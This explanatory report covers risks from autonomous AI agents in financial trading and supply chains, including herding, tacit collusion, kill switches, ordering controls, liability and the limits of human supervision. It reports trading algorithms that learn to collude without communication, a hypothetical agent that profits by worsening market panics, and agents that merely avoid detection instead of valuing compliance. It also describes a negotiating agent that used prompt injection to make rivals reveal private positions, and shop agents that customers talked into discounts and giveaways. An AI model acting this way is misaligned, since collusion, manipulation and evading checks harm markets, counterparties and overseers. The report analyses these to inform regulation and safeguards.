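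Similarity between agents matters because independent mistakes mostly cancel out. If 100 agents each wrongly buy or sell €1 million of shares at random, the typical imbalance is about €10 million. If they all make the same mistake, the imbalance is €100 million.

Jonathan Hall, a former trader and an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, explains in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) how trading agents could become alike even if firms started with different ones. He expects money to flow to the most successful models and away from other traders. Once firms agree on the best design and their models can read all the available data, they have little reason to pay for a different approach. Firms that chase the same profits may also borrow more to keep up their returns, which makes them more sensitive to a shock. Hall compares this to the 1990s, when banks and funds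 hired mathematicians to copy strategies like those of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that almost collapsed in 1998. He describes his forecast as intuition, and his example shows that people with similar methods can cause the same problem without AI.

Hall also worries that a tiny change in prices could abruptly switch a model from buying to selling. In a 2014 experiment, researchers altered a picture of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, but an image-recognition network labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. If one fund's model made such an error, the fund could usually find other traders willing to take the opposite side. But if those traders used the same model, they could make the same error at the same moment.

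### Collusion without communication

Suppose a share trades at €100 but is worth €112, and only two agents have this information. Every 100 shares they buy raise the price by €1, and both pay the final price. Each agent has an incentive to buy many shares, but its purchases raise the price for both.

| What the agents do | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 400 each | €108 | €1,600 each |
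| Hold back together | 300 each | €106 | €1,800 each |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 300 and 450 | €107.50 | €1,350 and €2,025 |

An agent profits from cheating if the two meet only once. If they meet every day, the cheat still gains €225 once, but the other agent can respond by competing from then on. The cheat then earns €200 less each day than it would have by holding back, so two days of retaliation wipe out the gain. The agents do not need to make an agreement or exchange messages, because they can tell from an unexpectedly high price that someone has cheated. When both hold back, other investors sell their shares for €106 instead of €108, and the price reflects only half of what the agents know instead of two-thirds.

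The economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether software could learn such behaviour by itself, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024). They adapted a standard market model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In it, informed speculators know what an asset is worth, "noise traders" buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sees the total orders but not who sent them. The speculators in the simulation used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. For every situation and every possible order, the algorithm keeps an estimate of future profit and updates it after each trade:

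new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The parameter α determines how fast the algorithm learns, and δ determines how much weight it gives to later profits. The algorithm usually chooses the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. Hall reports that in some settings the speculators made almost as much profit as a full cartel, though nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

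The algorithms reached this result in two ways. When noise traders had little effect on the price, the algorithms learned a price trigger, holding back while the price stayed in the expected range and trading aggressively after it moved outside. This aggressive trading is the retaliation in the example above.

When noise was high, random trading hid any cheating, so the trigger could not work. The algorithms still held back, because they corrected overestimates but not underestimates. If a large order loses money through bad luck, the algorithm gives it a low estimate and stops trying it, so the estimate is never corrected. An algorithm that makes money on a large order through good luck repeats it until the average corrects the high estimate. Over time, the algorithms abandon too many large orders and settle on small ones. This restraint is probably more fragile, since a firm with a better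 learning method could profit by trading more without provoking retaliation.

Both routes made prices less informative and the market less liquid, so a trade of a given size moved the price further. Competition law only partly addresses this, because it mostly prohibits agreements between firms, and these algorithms never made one. Each firm's compliance staff would see only an agent placing modest, profitable orders.

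Hall also describes a more aggressive possibility, in which an agent that predicts other traders' behaviour learns that it earns the most when others have to sell in a panic. It would then have an incentive to make a shock worse, but might behave normally until one arrived. The simulations by Dou and his colleagues don't demonstrate this, so it remains a hypothesis.

### What simulated markets can show

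Q-learning algorithms cannot process news, so they are a poor guide to agents built on language models. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez Lira put language models into a simulated stock market, where they could follow instructions to act as value investors, momentum traders (who buy what has recently risen) or market makers. This supports the idea that one model can produce a variety of strategies. It also means that firms that independently write similar instructions could get similar trades.

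In 2025 the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic laboratory studies of herding, using language models in place of people. The models copied other traders less than people had and relied more on their own private information. This is good evidence against the kind of herding in which traders copy one another. But the traders in the experiment received different private information. Real agents may all read the same company announcement, and they can reach the same conclusion from it without copying one another.

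In a larger test now under way, the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, are studying AI portfolio managers (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). Researchers compare the language-model agents with simple rule-based ones. Ordinary algorithms can herd too, so a simulation with only AI agents could not show whether AI makes herding worse. BIS also plans to study what makes the agents' behaviour correlated, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions help.

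Simulations can show that a danger is possible and compare remedies under the same conditions, but they cannot establish how likely a real crisis is. Q-learning algorithms need very large numbers of similar rounds to settle on a strategy, while real markets change and firms replace their models. New competitors can also break up collusion. If ten agents shared the knowledge in the €112 example, one that cheated could triple its profit for a day, from €360 to €1,089, so holding back would be harder to sustain. Language models may have read about a well-known experiment during training, and may behave differently with real money at stake.

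### Why agents might not make markets less stable

Agents could make markets steadier if firms design them differently from one another. Hall accepts that agents could be as diverse as human traders if they used different data and settings and sought profits over different periods. He thinks it quite possible that AI will increase diversity at first and reduce it later. In the Alpha Arena contests, different models with identical instructions traded very differently, which supports the view that agents can be diverse. But the contests did not test what happens when many firms use copies of one model.

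Agents that analyse information quickly could also bring prices closer to what assets are worth and buy when panicked people sell too cheaply. This helps only if the agents have money to spend and their risk limits let them buy during a fall. If those limits force them to cut their positions when prices swing, they will sell when buyers are most needed.

Existing circuit breakers would pause a crash caused by AI agents as readily as one caused by people, but they do not address collusion, because it causes no sudden fall in prices.

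A market-wide failure is unlikely today, mainly because only about 2% of firms in the main UK survey gave agents broad autonomy in 2026. That figure is less reassuring about the future, because the amplification of market swings by agents can grow faster than the number of firms using them. The number of firms is also a poor measure of how much money the agents control, and one large fund could matter more than 50 small ones.

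### How the Bank of England's position has changed

In 2024 Hall presented these dangers as a thought experiment about future systems. In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was preparing tests focused on herding during sell-offs (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

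The clearest change came in *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June 2026 by Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. Breeden (2026) argued that regulators must ask whether the whole financial system can observe and contain the behaviour of AI models, as well as whether each firm uses them well. She doubted that keeping a human in the loop for every action was realistic. The Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough, and CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* treats the speech as a potential shift. Breeden said that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed", but she announced no new rule.

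*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 12 November 2026) reported Hall's warning that agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank's financial stability report warned that agents at different institutions could respond to similar information and speed up movements of both investments and bank deposits, according to Business Quarter. This could happen even if each system worked as intended, so a firm that tests only whether its agent follows instructions would miss the problem.

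The Bank's concern has grown because AI has improved and firms are giving agents more authority, not because agents have already caused a crisis. In October the Chancellor asked the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to consider risks from agentic applications, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026).

Hall and Breeden both suggest changing what agents aim for. Hall proposes training them to respect the regulatory rule book, and checking that they value compliance itself, not just avoiding detection. This could discourage manipulation, but it would do less to prevent herding, because selling on bad news breaks no rule. Breeden raises the idea of including public policy goals in agents' objectives. An agent might, for example, lose part of its reward for selling into a steep fall. But a fund that holds back while its rivals sell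 could lose money for its clients. Few firms would want to adopt such a penalty alone, so regulators would have to require it of every firm.

Hall also recommends testing agents together in simulated markets to look for conditions in which they amplify a shock. A firm can do some of this with several copies of its own agent, but it has no access to its rivals' agents. A regulator could run agents from different firms in one simulation, provided the firms trusted it to keep their strategies secret.

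### Would a market-wide kill switch help?

A firm's kill switch stops only that firm's systems. Breeden said the simulation work could explore whether guardrails are needed to limit or stop trading market-wide "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* gave the idea more prominence than Breeden did, who spent one sentence on it. She did not specify what would trigger the guardrails, who would operate them or how to recognise AI orders, and the idea depends on all three.

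The simplest trigger would be a large price fall, but existing circuit breakers already respond to those. A new switch would add to them if it acted earlier or stopped only AI agents. It could trigger when a model malfunctions, but that would miss herding by agents that work as intended. It could also trigger when many agents suddenly sell the same shares, but honest traders do this too after bad news, so false alarms would be common. A trigger that was wrong on 1% of normal days would halt the market two or three times a year. If a real AI-driven crisis happened once every five years, there would be about 12 false halts for each necessary one.

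The operator would have to act within seconds, so it could not be a committee. An exchange could apply an automatic rule, as it does with circuit breakers, but it sees only its own market. In the 2010 flash crash, many shares kept falling after the futures exchange had paused trading. A halt in London could likewise leave the same agents selling related securities in New York, so exchanges and regulators in several countries would have to agree on the rule beforehand. The company that supplies the model could cut off every customer at once, but this might also stop a bank's fraud checks and would not affect firms that run their own copies of an open model.

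Exchanges would also need to know which orders come from AI agents. EU trade reports identify the algorithm behind a decision, but firms may send them as late as the next working day, and the identifier does not show whether the algorithm is a language model or a fixed rule. Some orders are hard to classify, such as those that an agent suggests and a trader approves without much thought, or those placed by a simple program that an agent wrote. Firms might also avoid labelling their orders as AI-generated if the label exposed them to halts that did not apply to their competitors.

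The FCA has begun some of the groundwork for other reasons. It plans to develop a framework for agentic finance that covers an agent's identity and the authority its user has given it, according to Legal 500. It also intends to extend its incident-reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses. A confidential register could usefully record each trading agent's model and version and how much money it controls. Regulators could then see in advance if many firms depended on one model. The register would be imperfect, because agents do not need the same model to behave alike and may behave differently even if they share one, but it would not interrupt trading.

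Even a well-aimed halt could cause selling, because traders who expect the market to close may hurry to sell while they still can. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall in a main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The index reached both thresholds on the first trading day. Three days later the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. The narrow gap between the thresholds probably encouraged the rush to sell. Agents may anticipate a halt faster than people do, especially if they know the exact trigger.

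Stopping only the agents creates a different problem, because it also removes buyers. Suppose traders want to sell €100 million of shares and buy €80 million, and agents account for €60 million of the selling and €50 million of the buying. Stopping the agents leaves €40 million of sell orders and €30 million of buy orders. The excess of selling falls from €20 million to €10 million, but there is now about €1.33 of selling for every €1 of buying, up from €1.25, so the price could fall further. The switch would work better if the agents were mostly selling, which an exchange could check only if it could identify their orders.

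Breeden's wording also allows for limiting trades instead of stopping them. An exchange could cap how much each agent sells per minute while leaving its buy orders in place. This would slow a sell-off, but it could prevent a fund from raising cash quickly enough to repay its investors. A firm could also get around the cap by splitting its orders among several agents, unless the cap applied to the whole firm.

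## Which supply chain decisions are being handed to software, and who limits them?

Shops and factories used software to reorder stock long before AI agents existed. Companies now also use AI to forecast demand, negotiate with suppliers, choose carriers and reroute shipments. They let it make many small decisions alone, but most still want a person to approve decisions that are large or affect several firms.

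### From the forecast to the delivery

A forecast is the easiest decision to automate because it doesn't commit a company to anything until someone acts on it. Essentia, a mattress manufacturer, uses software built by its founder to update its purchasing projections with every sale, purchase order and change in freight costs. The founder told TechTarget, a technology news site, that the company has stopped overbuying raw materials, but he gave no figures.

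Letting software reorder stock goes further, because each order spends money. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner write on Mondaq, a legal articles site, that Walmart uses agents to replenish stock and reroute shipments, and that agents at Flexport, a freight company, manage about 40% of its freight forwarding. The lawyers give no source for either claim and do not say how many of these decisions take effect without approval.

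Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate with suppliers at scale, according to the trade news site PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Walmart itself describes a more modest early pilot, in which a chatbot negotiated discounts and payment terms with 89 suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them. The start-up Everful promises much more, selling agents that find factories and handle orders for retailers in over 60 countries, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Everful raises $48.5M for AI agents that source products from factories*. The article describes the vendor's product but does not show how well the agents choose.

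Negotiating agents also create a new security problem. In a competition led by researchers at MIT, AI agents took part in more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm, polite agents generally did better than ruthless ones. But PYMNTS reports that one high performer used prompt injection to get its opponents to reveal their private negotiating positions. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a message so that the model reading it follows them. If a company gives its purchasing agent a maximum price, the same attack could expose it. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the maximum in separate software that accepts or rejects each offer.

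Many companies choose carriers with software that offers each load to carriers in ranked order until one accepts. An executive at Blue Yonder, which sells supply chain software, told TechTarget that computers can reliably load and route trucks when the work is highly structured, but that agents struggle when conditions differ from those they were programmed for. His caveat about agents is more credible than most vendor claims because it runs against his company's interest.

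Rerouting is harder, because one change can affect several firms. Mercury ships medical devices and biological samples that must stay within a set temperature range. If a flight from Boston to London is late, Mercury's staff may have to find another carrier, discuss the options with the customer, update the customs broker and notify the recipient. The company's chief executive does not expect to let AI handle such cases alone in the near future. Mercury uses a chatbot to answer its coordinators' questions, but even that failed at first because it drew on outdated files.

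SAP's head of digital supply chain told TechTarget that the technology is probably more mature than customers' trust in it. But SAP sells the technology, and Mercury's experience suggests that some of the customers' caution is justified.

### What the surveys show

The consultancy Capgemini surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries for its 2026 report on AI agents in supply chains. According to the trade publication MH&L News, 22% of their organisations had piloted or implemented agents, up from 16% in 2025, but only 25% of executives expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% the year before. Executives cited complex decisions, regulation and uneven data quality as obstacles, and 84% said that people must keep the authority to validate AI decisions.

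Capgemini sells AI and consulting services to such companies, so it benefits if adoption looks widespread. The fall in expectations is more convincing because it does not help Capgemini sell AI, although a need for human oversight can also create consulting work. The 22% includes pilots as well as systems in regular use, so the share of companies that rely on agents every day must be lower.

A second survey separates the stages of adoption but covers all AI, including plain forecasting tools. HFS Research (2026) and Genpact, an outsourcing company, asked 242 supply chain leaders how far they had got with adopting AI. Only 13% had deployed it in one or more areas, while 23% were implementing it, 25% were testing it, 22% planned to use it and 17% were not investing. BCG (2026), another consultancy, found that most deployments are still assistants for staff and narrow automation.

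The research company Gartner expects spending on supply chain software with agentic features to grow from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion in 2030, according to *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026). Metzger works for SAP. Spending is a poor measure of autonomy because a customer may buy such software and leave the agents switched off.

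### Ships without a crew

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, adopted an international safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but countries do not have to apply it yet. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

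The code covers navigation, communications, fire safety, search and rescue, and the centres where people operate ships remotely. It aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The master always keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when ashore. That gives investigators a named person to question after an accident, but a master on land needs a reliable connection to deal with a problem at sea.

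Few ships sail without a crew so far. The International Maritime Organization plans to gain experience with its voluntary code for autonomous ships before it writes a binding one. Driverless trucks, which already haul some freight in Texas, have no comparable international code for their operation.

### How a small change in demand grows

Supply chains can amplify errors even when every company behaves sensibly. In the bullwhip effect, small changes in customer demand grow into large swings in orders further up the chain.

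Suppose customers buy four crates of beer a week. A retailer orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each company keeps one week's demand in stock and judges demand by the latest order it has received. Its own order is:

order = crates just requested + (new stock target − old stock target)

Then customers start buying eight crates a week. The retailer has to replace the eight it sold and raise its stock from four to eight, so it orders 12. The wholesaler treats those 12 crates as the new level of demand. It orders 12 to replace them and eight more for its own stock, for a total of 20.

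| Stage | Usual week | First week of higher demand | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer orders | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Wholesaler orders | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Distributor orders | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Factory makes | 4 | 68 | 0 |

Customer demand has doubled, while production has risen 17-fold. The factory then has so much beer that it makes none for five weeks. Each company keeps one week of stock, so it raises its own order by twice the increase it sees. If each kept two weeks of stock, it would raise its order by three times the increase, and the factory would make 328 crates in the first week.

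Sharing information reduces the swing. If every company could see that customers were buying eight crates, each would raise its stock by only four and the factory would make 24. Real chains are harder to manage because orders and deliveries take time, and a company that forgets about goods already on their way may order them again.

### Language models in the beer game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the beer distribution game, which Trumpler and colleagues used to test their autonomy score. Each player sees only one company's part of the chain. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to compare language models with people and to test how consistently the models perform.

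A separate agent ran each of the four companies for 25 weeks, and the researchers repeated the game 30 times with each model. Customer demand rose from four units a week to eight. The cost consisted of charges for holding stock and for unfilled orders. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions.

| Agents | Average cost | Variation between runs | Most expensive run |
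|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. Long and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini cost 33% less than the student teams and Qwen-3 cost 77% less, both without special preparation. These percentages imply two different student costs, about 5,900 and 6,900, so the exact savings are uncertain. The students may also be too easy a benchmark. Earlier research found that managers do about as well as students in this game. But a real company would probably use a standard stock formula, and the paper gives no cost for one.

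The differences between runs matter more for oversight than the averages. Demand, instructions and rules were identical in every run, yet one game with GPT-5 mini cost more than twice the average. Orders varied little at the retailer but much more at the distributor and the factory. The researchers call this "agent bullwhip" because the network amplifies the models' own inconsistency. They confirmed it by holding demand at four units throughout, and orders still spread out over time.

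Typical errors were overreacting to unfilled orders and ignoring goods already on their way. Asking the model the same question 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, because the model's way of managing stock was flawed and most of the answers repeated the flaw. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 made a more basic error, breaking the ordering rules in more than 25% of cases.

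A simple spending limit cut Qwen-3's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%, without any training. However, the researchers set the limit at twice the total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A real company would have to estimate demand. If its estimate were too high, the limit would offer little protection, and if it were too low, the agent could not respond to a genuine surge.

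Training one shared model on the simulated experience of all four companies gave the best results, while training a separate model for each company on its own costs gave worse results than no training at all. This is discouraging for real supply chains, whose members are often separate businesses that do not share their costs. A manufacturer that improves its own agent may make its suppliers' problems worse.

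More information did not always help either. Showing every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model, but the more advanced models did worse when they also received five weeks of past demand and an analysis of it. A company should therefore test each new data feed before connecting it to an ordering agent.

### Agents that run a shop

The beer game has one product, fixed prices and no dishonest customers. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, ran a more realistic test. They let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and decided when to restock. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

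The agent was good at finding suppliers and noticed when stock ran low, but the shop lost money. The agent did not take an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Customers also talked it into discounts. When one of them objected to a discount for Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all the customers, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

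Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business grew to three cities. Anthropic credits the mandatory checks with much of the improvement.

Adding a second agent as "CEO" was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the CEO agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Anthropic explains that both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. Both were also ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee told them that US law forbids this. A company that uses one agent to approve another's orders should not count that approval as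 an independent check.

The agent could not make payments at any point in the second phase, so a person had to check every purchase. The improved results therefore do not show what the agent would have done with the company's money. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters run the shop. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

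Andon Labs has since removed some of the restrictions. In 2026 it gave another agent, Luna, $100,000 and a company credit card to run a San Francisco shop with two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna soon ordered too many candles, Bloomberg reported in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, which relays Bloomberg's story. Luna calculated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even, half of it to cover the $7,500 monthly rent. The shop was still losing money in September.

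At a café in Stockholm, another Andon Labs agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). These anecdotes come from a company that publicises its experiments, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors happen. They do show that spending limits can miss a bad order. An order for 120 eggs is cheap and normal for a café, so only a list of permitted products or a person who knows the kitchen would have stopped it.

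### Limits on what an agent can order

The most direct control is an authority limit, which caps what a system may commit to without approval. Lawyers writing on Mondaq recommend limits on money, quantities and route changes. An agent sends anything above the limit to a person. As in trading, the company also needs a limit on total commitments, because ten orders of €4,900 would each pass a €5,000 limit. Separate software should enforce both limits, since an agent may misread or ignore an instruction in its prompt.

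A list of approved suppliers keeps an agent from buying from a fraudulent or unsafe company that offers a low price. But if a flood or strike stops several approved suppliers at once, the list may leave the agent with too few. The agent can then search for alternatives, but someone has to check a new supplier before the company pays it. For medicines and safety parts, that check may take weeks, so a company should approve some reserve suppliers in advance.

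With staged release, a company expands an agent's authority step by step. At first the agent only recommends orders, and staff compare them with their own. Then it orders one type of product for one warehouse, and later it covers more. Gieger and Metzger recommend a similar path, in which people validate an agent's proposals at first and its autonomy grows as it becomes more accurate. The company should also be ready to go back a step, because good results during steady sales don't establish that an agent can handle Christmas demand.

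Buyers can reduce the cost of ordering errors by negotiating the right to cancel until the supplier packs the goods, or by ordering half now and confirming the rest after a few days. Suppliers may charge more for this flexibility. It is most useful for expensive goods that take a long time to arrive, and of little use for fresh fish that leaves the harbour within hours.

Finally, a company needs a way to operate manually during an outage. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, had to do this after a cyber attack in spring 2025. Some of its food shelves were empty, and manual work increased waste and costs. A failed ordering system would cause similar trouble, although the attack had nothing to do with AI agents. If a wholesaler's agent normally sends 2,000 orders a day and its five buyers can each place 100 by hand, the buyers could cover only a quarter of the orders. They would need a list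 of the most urgent products that they could read with the system down.

### A sales file that arrives twice

The lawyers on Mondaq warn that an agent could misread duplicated demand data and buy too much. Suppose a grocer's tills send each day's sales to an agent that reorders whatever was sold. If a network fault sends the same file twice, the agent counts both copies and doubles every order.

The grocer sold 200 cases of coffee and 100 cases of tea, which cost it €20 a case. The agent orders €8,000 of coffee instead of €4,000, and €4,000 of tea instead of €2,000. Across all products, the day's orders rise from €40,000 to €80,000.

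| Control | Coffee order | Tea order |
|---|---|---|
| Reject sales with a transaction number already counted | Prevents the error | Prevents the error |
| Approved suppliers only | Misses it | Misses it |
| A buyer signs orders above €5,000 | Holds the order | Misses it |
| Hold orders more than 50% above the recent average | Holds the order | Holds the order |
| Hold all orders if the day's total exceeds €60,000 | Holds the order | Holds the order |

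The check on transaction numbers is best here because it removes the false data before the agent uses it. But it would miss the duplicates if the tills gave the second copy new numbers. The comparison with recent orders would catch the doubling whatever its cause. It would also hold some correct orders, such as those placed before a public holiday, and staff would have to review them.

The €5,000 threshold stops the coffee order but not the tea order, although the agent made the same mistake in both. The buyer still has to notice that 400 cases of coffee is unusual, so the approval screen should show last week's order next to the new one. The limit on the day's total has to apply before any order is sent. If the software stopped only after spending €60,000, it would already have sent most of the wrong orders.

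If all these checks failed, the loss would depend on the product. Extra tea can stay on the shelf and reduce the next order, but extra milk may go to waste. The tea supplier might also mistake the order for a rise in demand and buy more itself, which would start a bullwhip effect even though customers' buying had not changed.

### Who pays for a wrong order?

A company usually has to pay for what its software agent orders. Under agency law, a company is bound by purchases that it authorised an employee to make. It can also be bound by an unauthorised purchase if it led the supplier to believe that the employee had authority. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot legally be an agent, and courts tend to treat its orders as the company's own. Nearly all US states have adopted a law under which computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it.

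A company's internal limit on what its software can order may not protect it against a supplier who does not know about the limit. The company can reduce this risk by writing the limit into its supply contract, for example by stating that orders above €5,000 are valid only with a buyer's confirmation.

The law on mistakes could help the buyer if the supplier must have realised that the order was an error, but this test is hard to apply when software is on both sides. In 2020 Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the programmer knew when writing the software and found no knowledge of a mistake. Courts elsewhere may decide differently, especially about AI agents whose developers cannot predict each order.

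Once the company has paid, it may try to recover the money from the agent's vendor, but standard contracts make this difficult. They typically cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer has paid, often a year's subscription, as the lawyers explain on Mondaq. They may also exclude indirect losses such as excess stock, urgent freight and lost production, the losses a purchasing agent is most likely to cause.

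Suppose a manufacturer pays €50,000 a year for an agent, which wrongly orders parts worth €600,000. The manufacturer resells them for €350,000, losing €250,000. If the vendor's liability is capped at one year's fees, the manufacturer bears at least €200,000 of the loss, and it could recover nothing if the contract excludes the cost of excess stock. Vendors have a reasonable argument for a cap, because they cannot control how much a customer allows the agent to spend. A fairer contract could tie the cap to the authority limit that both sides agreed on.

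The manufacturer would also have to show what caused the error. The model, the data, the settings and a lack of supervision could all have contributed, and a different company may be responsible for each. A log of the data the agent received, the software version and any approvals makes the cause easier to find. The lawyers advise customers to write access to these logs into the contract, since the vendor may otherwise hold the only copy.

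### When a shortage endangers the public

Most ordering errors only cost a company money, but an error can endanger the public when people need the product urgently, cannot easily replace it and depend on a few suppliers with little stock. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded a North Carolina factory that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in US hospitals, and many hospitals had to postpone operations. AI agents did not cause that shortage, but they could make a future one worse.

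Gieger and Metzger warn that companies using similar data and decision rules could all turn to the same suppliers. Suppose 100 hospitals each need ten boxes of a drug a week, but the supplier has only 900 boxes and shares them in proportion to orders. If every hospital orders ten, each gets nine. If agents at 99 hospitals predict the shortage and order 20 boxes each to secure a larger share, those hospitals still get only slightly more than nine, while the hospital that orders ten gets fewer than five. The supplier also receives orders for 1,990 boxes and can no longer tell how many patients need the drug.

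Each of those orders could be within its hospital's authority limit, so the hospitals' own controls would not help. The supplier could prevent the problem by dividing the boxes according to each hospital's past use. It would need to allow exceptions for hospitals with a sudden rise in patients, and a person would have to judge the requests for them.

Food shortages can develop in the same way, although shoppers can usually switch products. The danger is greater for infant formula, or in a remote town with a single shop. A company can set a minimum stock for essential goods and prohibit an agent from reducing that minimum to save money. If a pharmacy uses 20 packs of insulin a day and a delivery takes five days, a minimum of 100 packs would cover the wait at normal demand.

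Few legal rules address these purchasing decisions. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but that category does not include food or medicines. A hospital's ordering agent can therefore fall outside the Act's strictest duties even if patients depend on what it orders.

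## When does a human supervisor catch the machine's errors?

Many safeguards in all three sectors have a person make the final check. A remote worker confirms that a robotaxi may cross a junction, a trader watches for alerts, and a buyer signs the largest orders. These safeguards depend on the person usually spotting mistakes, but accident investigations and experiments show that people often miss them, especially when the machine is usually right.

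### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor can prevent harm only if five conditions hold at once:

- The person notices that something may be wrong.
- The person understands the situation well enough to judge it.
- There is time to act before the harm occurs.
- The person has the authority and the means to act.
- The person can still do the task, or can at least bring the system to a safe state.

Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that a supervisor needs enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough control to make a difference. They add that an organisation has to assign the role explicitly and train people for it.

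Oversight can fail when just one of the five conditions is missing. The remote worker who answered a Waymo car's question about a school bus in Austin had the authority to do so but misjudged the scene. Knight Capital's staff noticed the unwanted positions but did not understand their cause. If each condition holds in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all five hold in only 59%.

### Bainbridge's ironies

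*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation weakens several of the conditions that help supervisors catch errors. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. Supervisors therefore get the hardest cases, without the practice that the easy ones used to provide.

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, described three things operators lose when they supervise a machine instead of doing the work themselves. Their physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched a machine for years may be inexperienced again. Their knowledge becomes harder to recall when they rarely need it. They also lack a current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the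 plant was doing, but a supervisor who must take over suddenly has to act on very little information.

A stock planner could lose the same things. After two years of letting an agent place the orders, the planner may have forgotten which suppliers deliver late in December. The agent is most likely to fail when something unusual happens, so the planner's first manual order in two years may be difficult. A newly hired planner may never have learned the job.

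A supervisor who only monitors cannot check each decision as it happens if the computer works faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, so Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. Her last irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

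Her paper is an argument based on earlier research, not an experiment. Still, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields 30 years later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. The ironies don't affect every job equally. Waymo's remote staff, for example, don't steer, so they have less manual skill to lose, but they still need to judge unfamiliar scenes quickly.

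### Two ways to stop paying attention

Attention declines when little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments published in 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation complacency has a different cause. People who supervise a system that is usually right check it less as their good experience of it grows, so even a well-rested supervisor can be complacent from the first minute of a shift. Checking less is sometimes reasonable. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the system had done well before. But supervisors can't tell from a long run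 of successes when the next failure will come.

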